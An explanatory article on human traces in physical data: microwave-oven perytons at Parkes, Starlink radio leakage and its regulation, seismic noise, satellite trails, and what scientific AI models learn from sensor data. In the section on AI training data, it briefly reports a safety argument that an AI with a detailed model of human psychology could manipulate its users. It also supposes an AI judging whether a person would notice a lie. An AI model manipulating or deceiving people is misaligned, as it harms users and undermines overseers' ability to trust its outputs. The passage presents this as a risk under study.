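# Human Traces in Physical and Environmental Measurements

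## What is a human trace in physical data?

On 17 March 2015, staff at the Parkes radio telescope in Australia opened a microwave oven door while the oven was still heating, and the telescope picked up a radio burst that looked much like a pulse from deep space. Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*, had good reason to look for a cause on the site because the 25 bursts of this kind reported earlier had all arrived during office hours, mostly on weekdays.

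The burst was a human trace, meaning a feature of a physical measurement that would be different if people did not exist or had behaved differently. Instruments built to observe the sky, ground, air and sea continually record these traces, because people run transmitters, launch satellites, drive, burn fuel and work on a weekly schedule. Most scientists who encounter these traces want to remove them, and some want to study them. A few AI researchers want to know how much a machine could learn about humanity from measurements alone.

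The definition relies on a comparison with a world without people, which nobody can observe, so in practice scientists look for a time or place with fewer people in it. In *Environmental seismology*, Larose, Carrière and colleagues (2015) wanted a record free of weather, moisture and human activity to show how temperature alone affects seismic waves. They considered such a record hardly obtainable on Earth, so they used 1976 and 1977 data from four ground sensors at the Apollo 17 landing site on the Moon. Astronauts had placed even those sensors. Taken literally, the definition makes the existence of any dataset a human trace, since a world without people would have no instruments. Because this is true of every record, the interesting traces are features inside the record, such as a burst at lunchtime or a blank region where nobody installed a sensor.

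People get into a measurement by three routes, which differ in what a scientist can do about them.

- Emission: people give off something that the instrument picks up, as the oven did.
- Alteration: people change the thing being measured, as when mining or oil extraction changes the rock that seismic waves cross.
- Recording: people decide what to measure, where, when and how to write it down, as when most weather stations stand near towns and airports.

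An emission adds to the natural signal, so an observer can sometimes wait for it to stop or subtract it. Neither works for an alteration, because it changes the thing being measured. A seismometer above a drained oil field correctly measures the ground as it now is, so a filter has no unaltered signal to recover. Recording can leave the physical world unchanged, in which case the evidence is in the pattern of what the dataset contains and lacks. One activity can leave more than one kind of trace. Drilling, for example, shakes the ground while it lasts and leaves the rock changed afterwards.

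Where people place weather stations can bias a model trained on their measurements. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google forecasting system trained partly on data from roughly 5,000 airport weather stations and about 15,000 stations from regional networks, which lie mainly in Europe and North America. The system made strongly biased predictions for places with few stations, including the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude seas. To reduce this bias, the team added values for 2,000 random locations to every hour of data, interpolating them from a global gridded dataset.

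### Signal, noise and decibels

Scientists call the part of a record they want to study the signal and the rest noise, so which is which depends on the question. A seismologist timing earthquakes treats the rumble of a motorway as noise, while someone counting lorries would treat the earthquake as noise. Zhao and Ting (2026), in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*, similarly define a "nuisance" as a factor that a model should ignore for one task even if it matters for another. Their example is the marks an instrument leaves on its data. Discarding those marks may help a model transfer from one sky survey to another, but a later analysis may need them to work out how noisy the data are.

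Seismologists have gone further and built a method that runs on noise. Larose and colleagues explain it for two sensors, A and B, that record the ground continuously. The analyst shifts one record in time against the other by an amount τ, multiplies the two together moment by moment, and adds up the products:

C(τ) = ∫ φ_A(t) φ_B(t + τ) dt

Here φ_A and φ_B are the two records. A vibration that passes A and reaches B four seconds later makes the sum large at a shift of four seconds. If enough sources of vibration surround the sensors, the result shows how the ground carries a wave from A to B, as though someone had set off a controlled shock at A. Repeating the calculation every day reveals changes in the ground. If the travel time grows by one part in a thousand, the wave speed has fallen by the same fraction. Larose and colleagues describe the method's use in tracking water tables and detecting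 the loss of stiffness that precedes a landslide. Where traffic supplies part of the vibration, the measurement depends partly on human activity.

Frequency is the number of times a vibration repeats each second, measured in hertz (Hz). Seismic frequencies run from a few thousandths of a hertz, or one cycle in several minutes, to several hundred hertz. The search at Parkes covered frequencies around 1.4 gigahertz, or 1.4 billion cycles a second. A spectrum shows how much power a record contains at each frequency. An analyst computes it by splitting the record into single-frequency vibrations with the Fourier transform, then squaring the strength of each and averaging over time. Astronomers also use "spectrum" for light spread out by wavelength, since each wavelength of light corresponds to a frequency.

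Spectra are useful for finding people because many human sources produce signals mostly at particular frequencies. A motor turning at a fixed speed makes a narrow peak, and so does a building, which sways at a rate set by its shape and stiffness. In Larose and colleagues' simple model of a bending beam, doubling the height cuts the frequency to a quarter if all else is equal.

The strengths involved differ so widely that scientists usually compare them on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB). By the definition in IUPAC's *power level* (2025), an entry in the international chemistry union's compendium of terms, a power P has a level, relative to a reference power P₀, of

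L = 10 log₁₀(P/P₀) dB

An increase of 10 dB therefore means ten times the power, 20 dB a hundred times, and 3 dB about double. A drop of 30 dB leaves a thousandth of the power. Power often grows with the square of a wave's amplitude (the size of its swing), so the factor in front of the logarithm becomes 20 when comparing amplitudes. MathWorld's *Decibel* gives the same rule. If the ground moves half as far, its motion has dropped by about 6 dB. A decibel figure is always a ratio, so the statement that a street "is at 60 dB" has no meaning without a reference level. The signal-to-noise ratio needs no outside reference because it compares two parts of the same record.

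### Information about people

Decibels measure how strong a trace is. They do not measure how much anyone could learn from it, since a very loud hum that never changes says little about what people did on a given day. The quantity for that is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a fact about people X and a reading Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

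where the sum runs over every combination of a possible fact x and a possible reading y. The term p(x,y) is the probability that the two occur together, while p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. If the reading has nothing to do with the fact, the joint probability equals the product of the separate ones, every logarithm is zero, and the mutual information is zero. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.

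Suppose that a road near a seismometer is open on half of all days, and that the instrument reads "loud" on 90% of open days and 10% of closed days. The combinations open and loud, and closed and quiet, each have a probability of 0.45, while open and quiet, and closed and loud, each have a probability of 0.05. Taken separately, open, closed, loud and quiet each have a probability of 0.5. The mutual information between the reading and the state of the road is therefore 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about 0.53 bits, so one reading removes roughly half of the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the road is open.

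If the instrument were right only 60% of the time, a reading would carry about 0.03 bits. But if errors were independent, a majority vote of 101 such readings in one day would identify the state of the road correctly about 98% of the time. Faint traces add up in this way, and scientific archives are very large. Without independent errors, extra readings can add much less. A hundred readings all spoiled by the same gust of wind carry little more information than one.

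Mutual information also depends on which possibilities are considered. Every record in an archive comes from a world with people in it, so the existence of people never varies across the archive, and counting cases would give zero bits about it. Yet a reader who did not know whether people existed might find out from one page. Anyone can estimate the probabilities in the road example by counting days, but the probabilities for the existence of people have to come from the reader's prior uncertainty.

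A system cannot extract more information about people than its data contains. Zhao and Ting make this point about learned descriptions of the sky, which make information easier to use but cannot create it. This limit does not determine how a system uses the information it has. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) examined a model that estimates how far a galaxy's light has been stretched on its way to Earth, a stand-in for distance. One component held the clearest record of how spread out a galaxy looked, but switching it off hardly affected the estimates because other components held the same information. Dust within the galaxy was hard to read out anywhere in the model, yet most of the improvement from pictures depended on a different component, whose clearest known feature was its importance for dusty galaxies.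 A search for human information inside a model could therefore mislead, because an easily read trace may sit in a component that has little effect on the output, and a weak readout is poor evidence that nothing important is there.

The subject of the information also matters. The timing of the Parkes bursts is good evidence that something nearby is active in the daytime and mostly absent two days in seven, but very poor evidence about what those beings want or which arguments would persuade them. In terms of the formula, the same record can share much information with the answer to "is anyone at work near this sensor?" and almost none with the answer to "would this person notice a lie?" The boundary between these two kinds of information is not sharp, because a system that predicts a noisy Monday after a quiet Sunday has learned a regularity of human behaviour, even if it does not represent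 the cause as a job.

### What scientific AI models learn from

Most well-known AI systems learn from text and pictures that people made for each other, but models for science use other material. One of the largest in astronomy is AION-1, the model that Zhang and colleagues examined. In *AION-1*, Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than 200 million observations from five sky surveys, including pictures of about 122 million galaxies from one survey, and spectra and brightness measurements of stars, galaxies and quasars from others. People chose which parts of the sky to cover and how bright an object had to be to be included. For one survey, the team kept only galaxies that the telescope had photographed at least three times in every colour, and removed images spoiled by saturation or by the edge of the detector. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that such choices shape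 which kinds of galaxy the model emphasises.

Simulations are the cleanest data available because they use no sensors and can't pick up stray transmissions. *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) assembled 15 terabytes of them in 16 datasets, including exploding stars, turbulent gas and sound scattering through mazes. *Walrus* (McCabe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) drew on that collection and another to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 19 simulated datasets. Simulations can still contain human traces. One dataset in The Well, which follows a thin layer of fluid around a globe, starts from real weather data and uses the Earth's actual topography. Another simulates sound bouncing off a corrugated surface, a problem chosen because of its relevance to things people build. Ohana and colleagues connect it with antenna arrays and architecture.

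Seismic models take in human vibration more directly. In *Are Seismic Foundation Models More Than Glorified Feature Extractors?*, Laurenti, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired about 1.6 million earthquake recordings with 1.5 million windows of background noise (some 125,000 hours), from 462 networks. Their recordings have 100 samples a second, enough to capture vibrations up to 50 Hz. People cause much of the background noise above about 1 Hz, but the paper doesn't break the noise down by source. Each window is scaled to its own highest peak, which removes differences in loudness between days but preserves the shape of the spectrum.

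Most AI weather forecasting models have learned from ERA5, which provides hourly estimates of the state of the global atmosphere from 1940 onward (*Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*, 2026). Its makers feed observations into a physics-based weather model and keep the gridded result, which is called a reanalysis. *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026) reports interviews with developers who were trying to train directly on satellite and station data instead. This removes the physics-based model between the AI and the instruments, so the training data more directly reflects how people sited and ran those instruments.

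*Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026) proposes a single model for all the natural sciences that would learn from telescopes, temperature sensors, medical imagers and simulations. A language model would condense notes on each instrument and its calibration into a form that the scientific model could use alongside the measurements. This is a sensible way to tell a faulty detector from an unusual star, but it would also give a system trained on physical data an input derived from human writing.

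Other researchers would prefer training data that contain no information about people, for safety reasons. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* that a person checking an AI's design for, say, a transit system can trust a good-looking result more if the AI has information about transit but not about what people find convincing. They also expected a system with an accurate model of human psychology to be better at manipulating its users, and more dangerous if its makers had introduced a bug. They most wanted to exclude information about human preferences and judgement, which is a narrower aim than excluding every sign that people exist. They conceded that even abstract tasks such as puzzles reveal a little about the people who set them.

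## How do human radio signals get into telescope data?

The oven burst at Parkes was an unusual case of a common problem, radio-frequency interference (RFI). RFI is radio energy from human devices that a telescope picks up along with signals from the sky. Observatories cannot fully avoid it because the signals astronomers want are extremely weak and every telescope picks up a little radio energy from directions it is not pointing in.

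Astronomers measure the strength of a radio source in janskys (Jy). One jansky is 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre of collecting area per hertz of bandwidth, and cosmic signals are typically a few janskys or less. In *Detection of intended and unintended emissions from Starlink satellites*, Grigg, Tingay and colleagues (2023) observed a line of satellites that SpaceX had launched three days earlier for its Starlink internet service. At a distance of about 380 km, the satellites' signal reached about 220 Jy at 159.4 MHz. The team estimated that about 2 microwatts of power was enough to produce this signal, and a mobile phone at full power transmits roughly 100,000 times as much.

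Telescopes reach faint sources by averaging. A receiver's own noise has a power P that fluctuates at random, and averaging over a time t and a bandwidth Δf shrinks the fluctuations to

ΔP = P / √(Δf × t)

With a bandwidth of 10 MHz and 2,000 seconds of data, averaging reduces the random fluctuation in the receiver's noise, ΔP, to about 1/140,000 of the noise power, P. A steady interfering signal remains after averaging, just as a galaxy's signal does. According to *Towards Genuine Coexistence* (Indermuehle, McCallum and colleagues, 2026), the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for radio and telecommunications, considers interference to a single dish detrimental once it exceeds a tenth of ΔP. In this example, that is less than a millionth of the receiver's noise.

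A dish concentrates waves from one small patch of sky, its main beam, onto a receiver. It also responds weakly to waves from other directions, for instance when they bend round its rim. Engineers call these weaker responses sidelobes. In the standard model of a radio telescope, the far sidelobes are between a sixteenth and a fifth as sensitive as an antenna that receives equally from all directions. Indermuehle and colleagues calculated how a future fleet of 300,000 satellites would affect a 12-metre dish. About 10,000 satellites would be above the horizon at any moment. Usually none would be inside the main beam, which is about 0.6 degrees wide at 3 GHz, but the receiver would pick up the combined power of all 10,000 through the dish's sidelobes.

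Many low-frequency telescopes use small fixed antennas instead of a dish. These antennas respond to most of the sky at once, and a computer combines their signals to form a beam in the chosen direction. These beams also have sidelobes. A satellite overhead can also reflect a broadcast from beyond the horizon down to a site that the land would otherwise shield.

### Transmissions, by-products and leaks

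Satellites can interfere even at frequencies they have no permission to use. *SNIFFLES* (Indermuehle and Lourenço, 2026), the first report from a survey of satellite signals in Australia, sorts its detections into three classes.

- Intended emission: the signal an operator has permission to send, such as the service at 2,620 to 2,630 MHz that connects some Starlink satellites directly to ordinary mobile phones.
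- Unwanted emission: by-products of a transmitter outside the band it needs, such as harmonics, which appear at whole multiples of the intended frequency.
- Unintended electromagnetic radiation (UEMR): leakage from electronics that play no part in the transmission, such as power converters and onboard computers.

Harmonics arise because no amplifier reproduces a wave perfectly, and a slightly distorted wave contains multiples of the original frequency. The survey found the Starlink phone signal again at 5,240 to 5,260 MHz, 7,860 to 7,890 MHz and 10,480 to 10,520 MHz, which are two, three and four times the original frequency. The copy at 5,240 MHz came only from satellites that offer the phone service, and only while they were transmitting it, which is strong evidence that it is a harmonic. Indermuehle and Lourenço also cite its doubled Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by the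 satellite's motion. This adds little evidence, because Doppler shift is proportional to frequency and any source at 5,240 MHz on the same satellite would show the same shift.

Some signals are hard to classify. Phone-service satellites leak a narrow line at 2,595 MHz from an oscillator that helps generate the phone signal. Indermuehle and colleagues count it as an unwanted emission because the oscillator is part of the transmitter, although to an astronomer it looks much like a leak from a computer clock. The classification matters legally because international limits apply mainly to transmitters.

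### The Parkes perytons

The bursts at Parkes, which astronomers named perytons, were confusing because they imitated an effect of interstellar space. The thin gas between the stars contains free electrons, which slow low-frequency radio waves more than high-frequency ones. A sharp pulse from far away therefore arrives first at high frequencies and then sweeps downwards. The delay between a lower frequency ν₁ and a higher frequency ν₂, both in gigahertz, is

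Δt ≈ 4.15 ms × DM × (1/ν₁² − 1/ν₂²)

The dispersion measure (DM) is the number of free electrons per cubic centimetre, added up along the signal's path in parsecs (one parsec is about 3.26 light years). A large DM normally means a distant source. At a DM of 400, a pulse takes about half a second to sweep down the Parkes band from roughly 1.58 to 1.18 GHz.

Many perytons had an apparent DM of about 400, close to the 375 of the first known fast radio burst, a millisecond flash that seemed to come from far outside our galaxy. If something on the ground could imitate such a burst, all fast radio bursts were open to doubt. But there were already signs that the two differed. Perytons followed the 1/ν² law only roughly, while pulsars and fast radio bursts follow it precisely. Perytons also appeared in all 13 beams of the Parkes receiver, which point at different patches of sky, as a strong source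 close to the telescope would.

Petroff and colleagues searched old surveys and brought the number of known perytons to 46, and the office-hours pattern held. Perytons were most frequent around lunchtime, while fast radio bursts were no more common at one time of day than another.

An interference monitor linked the perytons to an appliance. The Parkes observatory installed it in December 2014 to scan for local interference from 402 MHz to 3 GHz. Three perytons occurred in one week of January 2015, and each time the monitor recorded strong emission between 2.3 and 2.5 GHz, a range that microwave ovens and wireless internet use. An identical monitor 400 km away recorded similar emission during only one of the three events, which the team attributed to coincidence. During another, a telescope in India was observing the same part of the sky and detected nothing. The source was therefore almost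 certainly at Parkes.

But the monitor also logged several hundred spikes in the same range, mostly between 9 am and 5 pm, and very few coincided with a peryton, so running an oven was evidently not enough to produce one. On 27 February 2015 the team heated mugs of water in three ovens on the site and recorded one peryton, but later learned that someone had been using the staff kitchen's oven at the time for unrelated reasons. A second attempt on 12 March, with the telescope pointing where perytons had been most frequent, produced none.

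On 17 March the team opened the doors of microwave ovens mid-cycle. The staff kitchen's oven produced three bright perytons exactly when its door was opened, with DMs of 410.3, 410.3 and 399.6. An oven in the visitors' centre produced six more, with DMs between about 190 and 260. Opening the door produced a peryton about half the time. Petroff and colleagues concluded that the magnetron, the tube that generates the microwaves, gives off a burst as it shuts down, and that an open door lets the burst escape. They could not explain why the burst sweeps in frequency.

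Once the team knew the cause, they could use old recordings to infer which ovens had produced the bursts. An oven's signal reaches the receiver only when the dish does not block the line between them. Almost all the bursts with a DM above 300 came when the telescope's position left a clear line to the staff kitchen, in a building called the Woolshed. The bursts with lower DMs were consistent with ovens in the visitors' centre or the observers' quarters. All five weekend bursts had lower DMs, as expected when most staff were away and nobody was using the Woolshed kitchen.

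Sixteen of the 46 perytons came within seven minutes on 23 June 1998, and eight of the 15 gaps between them lasted 22 seconds to within 0.3 seconds. That is too regular for someone opening a door by hand, but it matches the oven's service manual, which gives 22 seconds as the period at which the magnetron switches on and off when the user selects less than full power. The person at the oven had probably chosen a lower setting and opened the door several times, restarting the cycle each time. The bursts also kept to a two-second beat, which suggests that a quartz clock controlled the cycle, and the oven does have a digital clock display. Most of these bursts must have escaped through a closed door. The team could not reproduce this and could only guess that kitchen foil caught in the door had acted as an antenna.

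The sky survey's data had therefore held a record of an oven's power setting for 17 years. The recordings showed that the signals repeated at 22-second intervals and occurred during working hours, but the team also needed the service manual, the layout of the buildings and access to the kitchen to trace them to an oven. The same knowledge ruled out the ovens as the source of the first fast radio burst, which arrived at 5:50 in the morning, when the visitors' centre was closed and the dish blocked the line to the Woolshed oven.

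### Starlink at the SKA-Low site

Observatory staff can ban microwave ovens from the site, but they can't control satellites. The largest survey of satellite interference at low frequencies comes from the Western Australian site of SKA-Low, the low-frequency half of the Square Kilometre Array. The telescope is still under construction and will observe between 50 and 350 MHz. One of its main aims is to detect hydrogen from the first billion years of the universe, when the first stars and galaxies were forming.

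For *The growing impact of unintended Starlink broadband emission on radio astronomy*, Grigg and colleagues (2025) recorded the whole sky every two seconds for about 29 days, using a prototype station with 256 fixed antennas in a circle about 35 metres across. They usually spent one day on each of 24 frequencies. They split each recording into 31 narrow channels and two polarisations (the directions in which the wave's electric field swings), which gave about 76 million images.

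To look for satellites, the team averaged the 31 channels, calculated where every catalogued satellite in low orbit should appear, and tested for a bright spot there. They counted a satellite as identified only if at least five detections followed its predicted path. The search produced 112,534 detections of 1,806 different Starlink satellites, or 28% of those in orbit on the last day. The team identified 76% of the main "v2-mini" type and 71% of the version that connects to phones, but only eight of the older v1.5 satellites and none of the oldest. A more sensitive European telescope had detected weaker radiation from the old satellites, so these results do not show that they emit no radiation.

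At the two worst frequencies, 161.7 and 170.5 MHz, almost 30% of the images contained at least one identified Starlink satellite. The true share is probably higher, because the team rejected uncertain detections to avoid false matches. Some of the signals were intended. Short pulses every 100 seconds near 137 MHz resembled pulses in the 2023 observations that SpaceX had confirmed came from transmitters for tracking and control. But most of the detections were broadband unintended electromagnetic radiation (UEMR).

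The survey also found UEMR in bands that the ITU protects for radio astronomy, which make up 3.7% of SKA-Low's range. It detected 13 satellites between 73 and 74.6 MHz, and 703 between 150.05 and 153 MHz. The Starlink satellites in view contributed at least 93 Jy, averaged over time. Other astronomers had earlier estimated that 0.001 Jy of interference could overwhelm the search for early hydrogen. The satellite figure is nearly 100,000 times larger, though the two are not directly comparable because part of the satellites' energy would not enter the hydrogen measurement.

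The telescope also detected four satellites at 99.7 MHz, the frequency of a 10-kilowatt FM transmitter in Geraldton, a city about 300 km away. The signals were strongest when the satellites were closest to Geraldton, and Grigg and colleagues concluded that the satellites were reflecting the broadcast. Three of the four were flying unusually low and were probably still climbing to their working orbits. During the climb, their solar panels may be at a good angle for reflection.

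Nobody outside SpaceX knows for certain which component produces the unintended electromagnetic radiation (UEMR). After the team detected it from satellites raising their orbits, SpaceX engineers told them in 2023 that the likely source was the propulsion system or the flight electronics. The propulsion system is now a less convincing explanation, because the 2025 survey found steady radiation from satellites already at their working altitude, where thrusters fire only occasionally.

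Tingay, Hellbourg and colleagues (2026), in *A measurement-based approach to EPFD calculation*, compared the survey's measurements with the ITU's criteria. Regulators normally simulate a constellation, add up the power that a telescope would receive through its main beam and sidelobes, and average it over 2,000 seconds for each direction in the sky. A single satellite system should exceed the threshold for detrimental interference in no more than 2% of the resulting samples. Simulation does not work for UEMR because nobody knows how strongly, or in which directions, the electronics leak radiation. The team used measured signals in the calculation instead and found that about 50 to 70% of samples near 150 MHz exceeded the threshold. Meeting the 2% criterion would require cutting the emissions by 16.3 to 18.6 dB, a factor of about 43 to 72.

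This is probably an underestimate, because the survey missed weak signals and ignored satellites less than 20 degrees above the horizon. One of the two frequency channels analyzed extended slightly beyond the protected band. That band, 150.05 to 153 MHz, has primary legal protection in Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Australia and India, but not in the Americas.

### Higher frequencies and proposed limits

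The SNIFFLES survey covers 1 to 26 GHz. Since April 2024, Indermuehle and Lourenço have used the 22-metre Mopra telescope in New South Wales to follow individual satellites across the sky, checking that each signal's Doppler shift matches the satellite's predicted motion. Their first report covers 4,629 observations of four constellations over about 376 hours. It lists 2,345 detections at more than 300 frequencies, including 1,787 detections from Starlink's phone-service satellites. Every constellation was detected except Amazon Leo, which was not yet in service. Operators have been reducing some of the signals during the survey, so these totals do not represent current emissions.

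A few signals fell in primary radio astronomy bands. The clearest case is a line from Starlink satellites at 2,700 MHz, the upper edge of a band in which the rules prohibit all emissions. The signal enters the band only while the satellite is moving away, when the Doppler shift lowers its frequency. Indermuehle and Lourenço report it in ten of 13 observations (76.9%) of one Starlink version, so the line is clearly common but the exact rate is uncertain. A signal from a OneWeb satellite at 1,613.19 MHz, in a band that protects observations of the hydroxyl molecule in space, appeared in one of eight observations.

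Many of the signals that leak from satellites are at round-number frequencies, such as 1,350, 1,440, 1,620 and 2,700 MHz. Indermuehle and colleagues attribute narrow lines of this kind to clocks and digital circuits, whose output varies between satellite versions. The survey also detected familiar Starlink frequencies from objects that matched no satellite in the public catalogue. Indermuehle and Lourenço suspect that these were satellites from Starshield, the military version of Starlink, whose orbits are not public. If so, the frequencies matched because the two kinds of satellite share electronics.

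*Towards Genuine Coexistence* uses the survey's measurements to propose limits for each satellite, working backwards from the total interference that a telescope can tolerate. If the number of similar satellites grows from N₀ to N, their combined power rises by 10 log₁₀(N/N₀) decibels, so the permitted level for each must fall by the same amount. Going from the roughly 12,000 satellites in the calculation to 300,000 would lower each satellite's limit by 14 dB.

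The limit depends on the type of observation. Very long baseline interferometry (VLBI) combines telescopes that are often continents apart, and interference at one site rarely matches interference at another. The ITU therefore tolerates interference of up to 1% of the receiver's noise, about 40 dB more than for a single dish. For a fleet of 300,000 satellites, Indermuehle and colleagues propose the following maximum field strengths, measured in a 1 MHz band 10 metres from a satellite.

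| Observation | Proposed limit, relative to 1 microvolt per metre | Same limit as a field strength | Excess of current satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLBI | 65 to 70 dB | about 1.8 to 3.2 millivolts per metre | about 20 dB at the 7,860 MHz harmonic |
| Single dish | 18 to 46 dB | about 8 to 200 microvolts per metre | 20 to 75 dB at every calibrated detection |

Growth in the fleet accounts for only 14 dB of the excess. Even the smallest single-dish excess, 20 dB, would still be about 6 dB with today's number of satellites. The limits rest on cautious assumptions, including that the satellites radiate continuously and equally in all directions. Outside the protected bands, astronomers have no general right to protection, and the team had to interpolate between official thresholds.

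Satellite navigation systems need precise measurements of the Earth's rotation, which geodesists make with VLBI. Indermuehle and colleagues calculate that the harmonic at 5,240 MHz already exceeds the VLBI threshold in 68% of the simulated combinations of direction and time. Narrow-band UEMR stays below that threshold, so transmitter harmonics are a bigger problem for these measurements than radiation leaking from electronics.

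### What the rules cover

The Radio Regulations, an international treaty under the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), divide the spectrum among different uses. They define radiation as any outward flow of radio energy, and emission as radiation from a radio transmitting station. Limits on unwanted emissions apply to frequencies outside the bandwidth that a transmission needs. A leaking power converter doesn't transmit anything or need any bandwidth, so neither the definition of emission nor the limits fit it. The ITU has published an article stating that unintended electromagnetic radiation (UEMR) "is not regulated at ITU-R", its radio division.

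Indermuehle and Lourenço argue that the treaty nevertheless contains the necessary principle in provision 15.12, which obliges governments to take all practicable steps to stop electrical apparatus "of any kind" from causing harmful interference. They acknowledge that other readings are legitimate, and that the treaty lacks a definition of this radiation, a method for measuring it in orbit, numerical limits and a means of enforcement. Ground equipment must meet interference standards, but no such standard is mandatory in space. The standards satellite makers use protect a spacecraft's systems from each other. Laboratory tests also miss some leaks, because a chamber cannot reproduce orbital temperatures or the electrical behaviour of fully extended solar panels.

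The discussions have advanced but have not yet produced limits. Working Party 7D, the ITU's radio astronomy group, met from 14 to 24 September 2026. The ITU's list of documents from the meeting includes a preliminary draft report on "unintended radio frequency energy", a newer name for UEMR. Before the meeting, the text was only a working document. An ITU report informs governments but does not bind them.

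The bodies that write equipment standards could set limits instead. WIA's *A Noisier Radio Sky* (2026), an Australian amateur radio society's summary of an ITU article, describes joint work by the ITU, the International Organization for Standardization and CISPR (the international committee on radio interference) on limits for spacecraft. European radio astronomers' frequency committee has also joined CISPR, according to ESF's *Committee on Radio Astronomy Frequencies (CRAF) admitted to CISPR*.

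Governments will next revise the Radio Regulations at a conference in 2027. A briefing by Uganda's National Preparatory Committee (2026) sets out the main proposals on satellites and radio astronomy. These proposals cover the by-products of satellite transmitters in bands at 10.6 GHz and above, so they would not limit the leakage that the SKA-Low survey found between 73 and 235 MHz.

### Radio-quiet zones and the far side of the Moon

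Astronomers have traditionally avoided radio-frequency interference (RFI) by building observatories far from people. Australian law makes the SKA-Low site a radio-quiet zone, and hills help shield other sites. Indermuehle and Lourenço report that the terrain around one observatory in New South Wales weakens signals from the ground by tens of decibels. But a satellite above the horizon has a clear path to the telescope, and its operator may answer to another country's regulator.

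*ITU-R Working Party 7D* (Indermühle, 2025), a presentation by the group's chair, who was also the SNIFFLES report's lead author, illustrates the loss with ASKAP, a telescope in the same quiet zone. Hydrogen emits at 1,420 MHz, but the expansion of the universe lowers the frequency on the way, so each received frequency corresponds to a period in the past. Interference that fills a frequency hides that period. Indermühle lists seven such gaps. One hides hydrogen from 3.9 to 4.1 billion years ago, at about 1,084 to 1,101 MHz, a range that includes the 1,090 MHz signals of aircraft transponders. Another hides hydrogen from 2.7 to 2.8 billion years ago, at about 1,174 to 1,184 MHz, where GPS satellites transmit.

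Satellite operators can help reduce interference from intended signals. Slides from the SKAO, the organisation building the Square Kilometre Array, describe satellites that steer their beams away from where a telescope is pointing, or briefly stop transmitting as they cross its view. These measures don't prevent unintended electromagnetic radiation (UEMR), because the satellites' electronics keep running when the transmitter is off.

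The 2027 conference will also consider whether to recognise two quiet zones internationally, one around the Square Kilometre Array's site in South Africa and one around the ALMA observatory in Chile. Uganda's committee says some governments want no change, arguing that such zones are a national matter and do not apply to space stations. The alternative it describes, modelled on an existing rule for the far side of the Moon, would urge governments to limit satellite interference in the two zones, partly through voluntary measures.

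The far side of the Moon never faces the Earth, so the Moon blocks transmissions from the ground and from satellites in low Earth orbit. The Radio Regulations designate a Shielded Zone of the Moon for radio astronomy, but missions have only begun to use it. China's Chang'e 4 made the first far-side landing in January 2019 and carried a low-frequency radio instrument, but electrical noise from the lander contaminated the readings. NASA and the US Department of Energy developed a small radio telescope, LuSEE-Night, for the far side. As of 2025, a commercial lander was planned to deliver it in 2026 and then shut down permanently so that the lander's electronics would not interfere.

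More lunar missions would bring more transmitters and electronics into the shielded zone. Indermühle names this growth in missions as a concern for the 2027 conference. The papers from the September 2026 meeting already include a draft recommendation on interference thresholds for the zone and a working document on UEMR there.

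## What do satellites leave in telescope images?

The satellites that leak energy into radio telescopes also reflect sunlight. When a sunlit satellite crosses an optical telescope's view during an exposure, it leaves a bright line in the image, called a satellite trail. Trails form after sunset and before dawn, when the telescope is in the Earth's shadow but sunlight still reaches satellites hundreds of kilometres up.

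A satellite passing 550 km overhead at 7.6 km per second crosses about 0.8 degrees of sky each second (7.6/550 of a radian). The camera at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile images a patch of sky 3.5 degrees wide, about seven times the width of the full Moon, so the satellite crosses it in under five seconds. Exposures there last 15 to 30 seconds, long enough for most trails to run from one edge of the image to the other.

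Motion also spreads the satellite's light along the line. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. Fainter objects have larger magnitudes, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. A satellite of magnitude 7 is just too faint for the naked eye. At Rubin, each point along its trail is about as bright as a star of magnitude 18.3, according to *Large or bright satellite constellations* (Hainaut, 2026). That is roughly 33,000 times fainter than the satellite, but more than 400 times brighter than the faintest star a single exposure can detect.

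### Why twilight is worst

A satellite at height h directly overhead stays in sunlight until the Sun is an angle θ below the horizon, where

cos θ = R / (R + h)

and R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. The angle is 23 degrees for a satellite at 550 km and 30 degrees for one at 1,000 km. Astronomers treat the sky as fully dark once the Sun is 18 degrees down, so low satellites overhead go dark fairly soon after observing begins. Higher ones stay lit for longer, as do satellites low in the sky on the Sun's side.

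Hainaut, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory (ESO), simulated about 64,500 communications satellites with the Sun 21 degrees below the horizon. As an example, he used a camera on ESO's Very Large Telescope in Chile that takes five-minute exposures of a patch of sky a tenth of a degree wide. Its images would contain an average of 0.15 trails when taken straight overhead and 0.8 when taken 30 degrees above the horizon on the Sun's side. *SPHEREx confirms predictions for artificial satellite trail pollution in Low Earth Orbit* (Borlaff, Marcum and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier forecasts for Rubin, which has a much wider field. Assuming 26,000 to 48,000 satellites, those forecasts put trails in 20% of images taken at midnight and in 30 to 80% of those taken at the beginning and end of the night.

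### What happens to the pixels

A satellite trail adds light to every pixel it crosses. Astronomers can estimate the added light and subtract it, but light arrives as individual photons, and the count from a source that delivers N photons on average varies randomly by about √N. If a satellite adds 10,000 photons to a pixel, even a perfect subtraction of the average leaves a random error of about 100 photons, enough to hide a galaxy that contributed 20. Software can mark the affected pixels so that later analysis ignores them, but it cannot recover what was behind the trail.

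Brighter satellites do more damage to images. Rubin's camera has 189 light-sensitive chips in groups of nine, with densely packed electronics. A trail that saturates one chip disturbs the circuits of its neighbours and produces parallel ghost trails across the group. Astronomers ask operators to keep satellites fainter than magnitude 7, adjusted to a distance of 550 km, partly to avoid these ghost trails and partly to keep the satellites invisible to the naked eye.

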